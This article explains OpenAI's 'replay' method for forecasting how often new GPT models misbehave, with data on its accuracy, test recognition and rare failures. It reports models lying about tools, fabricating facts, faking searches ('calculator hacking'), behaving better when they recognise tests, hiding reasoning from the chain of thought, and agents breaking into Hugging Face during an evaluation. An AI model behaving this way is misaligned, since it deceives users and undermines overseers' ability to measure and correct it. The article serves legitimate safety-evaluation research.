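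The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. The analysts also left out large companies' accounts, programs that call the model directly, the coding product Codex, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply to this part of OpenAI's traffic.

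They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. One of these, which they call calculator hacking, appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched.

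### Predicting which way a rate will move

OpenAI already tested new models on difficult prompts, which are real conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. These prompts can show whether a new model does better or worse than the last one on the problems they cover. They exist for nine of the 20 categories, so three releases give 27 comparisons with replay.

In 13 of these 27 comparisons, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 27, replay was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

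The two methods differ on five comparisons, which come from only two categories. Three concern extremism, where no model failed any of the difficult prompts, so those prompts predicted no change and were counted as wrong each time. The other two concern help with violent wrongdoing. Excluding the extremism comparisons, replay was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven times out of ten. Extremist replies were also very rare. GPT-5.1 produced about two per 100,000, or about four in a sample of 200,000.

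The extremism result is still evidence against the difficult prompts, because a test that no model fails can't show which model is worse. But 13 comparisons from one company's products are too few to estimate the size of replay's advantage.

### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and real rates across the 60 pairs of category and release. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

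The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the rates that Williams and colleagues list give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes every rate is the same as under GPT-5.2.

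Other comparisons also didn't clearly show that replay predicted better than assuming no change. Replay was closer to the real GPT-5.4 rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and the planned test of whether it was better overall gave p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence that it was. The table shows six of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast from replay | GPT-5.4, real rate |
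|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Replay correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, a rise that a developer who assumed no change would have missed. For calculator hacking, it predicted such a large fall that a developer who trusted it would have thought the problem nearly solved, but the real rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

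Replay beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine. This comparison favours replay, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group. Nobody knows in advance which categories will be in that group. Even so, developers most need early warning of large rises, and assuming no change can never provide it.

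The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, the team corrected two errors in its comparison figures, and both corrections made replay look worse.

| Forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against difficult prompts |
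|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| After release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts the team made entirely before a release did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final result against difficult prompts shouldn't count as confirmation.

### Changed use or imperfect replay

A replay forecast can be wrong because people used the new model differently or because the replay didn't reproduce the conditions in the real product. After a release, analysts can separate these causes by also replaying the new model on its own users' conversations.

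Suppose that, per 100,000 replies, a new model misbehaves 40 times in real use, 20 times when analysts replay its own conversations, and 25 times when they replay the old model's. Replaying its own conversations leaves the use unchanged, so the gap between 40 and 20 comes from imperfect replay, and the gap between 20 and 25 comes from changed use. The forecast of 25 is too low by a factor of only 1.6 because the two errors partly cancel.

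Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 and found that imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. If the replay had matched the product exactly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was that the replays ran on different software from the system that serves ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since fixed this.

This result supports carrying a record of use from one release to the next, and it fits the modest shifts in ChatGPT's broad topics over a year. But it comes from one release, about three months after the previous one in the same product.

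Use also changed between releases. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation came from OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay, although a longer period would include more seasonal use, such as tax questions.

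Developers can estimate part of the error before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the resulting failure rates with its real ones, which they already know.

### Replaying older public conversations

People outside OpenAI can't see its logs, so the team also tried the public WildChat collection, which contains a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each new model. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. In 63.9% of cases, the team could use WildChat to tell which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

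*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes how much the collection differs from current use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Yet GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on these old conversations about as often as it did in deployment. The behavior came from the new model, and ordinary questions were enough to trigger it.

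The old conversations were much worse at predicting failures in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, including lies about tools and false claims of finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. They also report an average error of only 3.6 across all misbehaviour of this general type, so they must have calculated the two figures differently. The figure of 37 is therefore better evidence that the old conversations predict these categories poorly than of how large the errors are.

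Outsiders also can't read the chain of thought, the reasoning that these models write before they answer. The average error in the honesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when the grader couldn't see it, but the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll used the same collection to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly be measuring common faults such as overconfidence, even though Petri is meant to find rarer and more serious ones.

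### When a model recognises the test

An ordinary program can't react to being tested unless someone has written code for it. A language model can infer from the style of a question that it is being tested, and may then behave better. This is called evaluation awareness. It makes a test unrepresentative in a way that comparing topics would not reveal, because a test question can match what users ask about and still contain a cue that real requests lack. The cue is part of the input x, so the test measures f on inputs that seldom occur in service.

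Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies every test correctly, the measured rate will be 0.1%. If it also misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, its rate in service will be about 0.96%, nearly ten times as high.

To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to another copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs on traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Many of the real conversations it got wrong were from people trying out the model or asking for help with homework. Cues such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py" made the traditional tests easy to spot.

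A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the team also searched the chain of thought for remarks about it. GPT-5.2 made such remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on tests of its honesty and obedience, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone would grade or supervise the work in 62% to 76% of those test runs and 0.12% of real conversations. In replayed conversations, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures.

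These are good results for replay, but two of the three measures count only what a model writes down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its newest flagship model, says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that Astra was nevertheless much more likely than Sol to mention being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this made its tests of Astra less useful.

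A model that writes down less of its reasoning could also make replay forecasts look more accurate than they are. In the study, a fact counts as fabricated if the model presents it as true but its chain of thought indicates otherwise. If a later model fabricated just as often without revealing this in its chain of thought, the measured rate would fall in both replays and real conversations, and the forecast would seem right.

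### Failures too rare for the sample

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a replay of a million conversations includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. For a 95% chance, the developer would have to replay 30 million. If the million contained no such failure, the 95% upper bound would be three in a million, 30 times the true rate.

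OpenAI says that in its experiments the method couldn't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would have a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 200,000 messages.

The limit for finding a new kind of misbehaviour is higher, because the audit has to detect it. Before looking at the data, the team predicted that GPT-5.4's real conversations would contain no new kind of dishonest or disobedient behaviour more common than about one in 35,000. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 should include about 20 cases, and the chance of fewer than ten is about 0.5%. The audit found no new kinds, consistent with the prediction. But the calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times or more. The only evidence for this is calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which the audit would have caught but which was fairly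 common.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has data on a related weakness. OpenAI's monitor rates misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed one category at a time from the monitor's instructions. Of the cases previously rated 3, 95% still received at least a 2, but fewer than half still received a 3. An unfamiliar failure could therefore appear in the sample and be flagged, but still not reach a human reviewer.

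OpenAI emphasises that developers can increase coverage by replaying more conversations, which takes computing power instead of human effort. This helps find rare failures, but Zhao points out that more observations don't correct an unrepresentative profile or a biased judge.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations where trouble is likely, then correcting for the excess. Musa and Williams used this method, called importance sampling, for recovery from hardware failure. Suppose the failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations always involves one medical topic, which makes up one conversation in 1,000. The failure rate within that topic is then one in 10,000, so replaying 100,000 conversations on the topic should produce about ten failures. Multiplying 10/100,000 by 1/1,000 gives the correct overall rate.

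A large company can collect the 100 million conversations needed to find that many on the topic, but knowing the right topic is harder. If the developer also replayed a million conversations on other topics and saw no failures, the failure rate on those topics could still be three in a million, so the upper bound for the whole service would barely improve.

Other researchers have tried to estimate the chance of a failure without waiting for one to occur. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it might write, so evaluators can often calculate how likely a specified bad answer is even if the model never gives it in testing. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, calculated this probability for each request in a sample. They found that the highest probabilities rose predictably as the sample grew, and used the trend to make forecasts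 for up to about 1,000 times as many requests.

*Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compared two ways of estimating these probabilities on small models. One searches for inputs that lead to the rare output and corrects its estimate for the search. The other extrapolates from the model's internal scores. Both were better than random sampling, and the search method was the better of the two.

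These methods extrapolate from a sample to rarer events of the kind it already contains. They assume that future requests will come from the same source, and someone has to specify the bad output in advance. A trend fitted to 100,000 chats can't account for a kind of request that none of those users made.

### Forecasts in published safety reports

OpenAI has started publishing replay forecasts in its system cards. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, estimates that about 56 in 100,000 of the model's replies would break the company's rules on harassment. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast was 37 harassing replies per 100,000, and the actual rate was 63.

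The card's estimate also leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards, so the company expects the rate in actual use to be lower. Outsiders can't check the forecast against users' experience unless OpenAI reports how many bad replies those safeguards stop.

The forbidden-content section of the September GPT-6 Astra card reports scores on difficult prompts, which it describes as unrepresentative of ordinary use. It gives no predicted rates for ordinary conversations. The card's summary does include a replay result for coding agents. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

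The summary doesn't give the number of flags. In the similar test for GPT-5.5, misbehaviour rated 3 occurred in 0.01% of cases. At that rate, 54,000 tasks would include about five such cases, and a drop from five to two or three could easily be due to chance. If the count included milder behaviour, the numbers would be larger and the comparison stronger.

*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the behaviour the system card presents as better alignment may be a warning sign. A model would also receive fewer flags if it recognised tests more often and wrote less in its chain of thought, so a lower count alone doesn't show a real improvement.

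### Agents and new tools

Agents are much harder to replay than chats. An agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and what it does next depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. Rebuilding all of them is often impossible. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems instead could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation the month before.

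Williams and colleagues instead had another language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, and gave the simulating model four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that it could repeat a tool's real answer or adapt it
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands
- a database of other tool calls and the answers they received
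- read-only access to network services

In a test of realism, a judge saw two versions of the same piece of work, one real and one simulated, and had to say which was real. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, close to the 50% that guessing would produce. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks produced rates of misbehaviour similar to those in real use.

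The judge and the simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they may have shared ideas of what a tool's answer looks like. A simulated answer can also be plausible but wrong. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often cause misbehaviour, so a simulator that made tools work a little too smoothly would lead to forecasts of misbehaviour that are too low. An unsigned reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that such failures also make models suspect they are being tested. The writer thinks this is why models without simulated tools suspected a test less often in replay than in real use.

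The record of the original task is also less useful when the new model takes very different actions from the old one. A more capable model is more likely to do that, and the developer most needs to see those unfamiliar actions.

Nubank, a Brazilian bank, uses simulated conversations to reject bad versions of its customer-service agents, and decides on releases from trials with real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank's engineers test the agents on batches of 100 simulated conversations, each of which takes under ten minutes. Tools that would change a customer's records return invented answers in the right format. These tests caught failed tool calls and a server with a missing component. Keeping the simulated tools in line with the real ones took continual work, and the engineers don't treat the results as a forecast.

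A new tool raises a further problem, because the old conversations come from people who didn't have it. Replaying them can still reveal some faults in how the model uses the tool. The WildChat users had never used GPT-5.1's browser, but their questions led the model to misuse it. But the old log can't contain the requests that people make because the tool exists. If a model has never been able to book flights, its users may have asked about fares, but few will have told it to buy a ticket and cancel the old one.

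Even a few requests that use a new tool matter when failures are rare. If one request in 1,000 uses the tool and 10% of those go wrong, they would double a failure rate estimated from replay at 10 per 100,000. A developer could use a staged release, giving the tool to a small group first and replaying that group's conversations, although early users may not be typical of later ones.

Some new products don't have the user messages that replay starts from. In late September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", which are always-on agents, to the Astra card. An agent that keeps working between messages can make a serious mistake hours after the last instruction, and a method that replaces only the next reply would miss it.

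Williams and colleagues warn that their results across the GPT-5 series are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. They add that if a new capability brings rare dangers that old conversations don't provoke, replaying more of the riskiest old conversations won't reveal them either. For those dangers, they recommend tests aimed directly at rare and severe failures.
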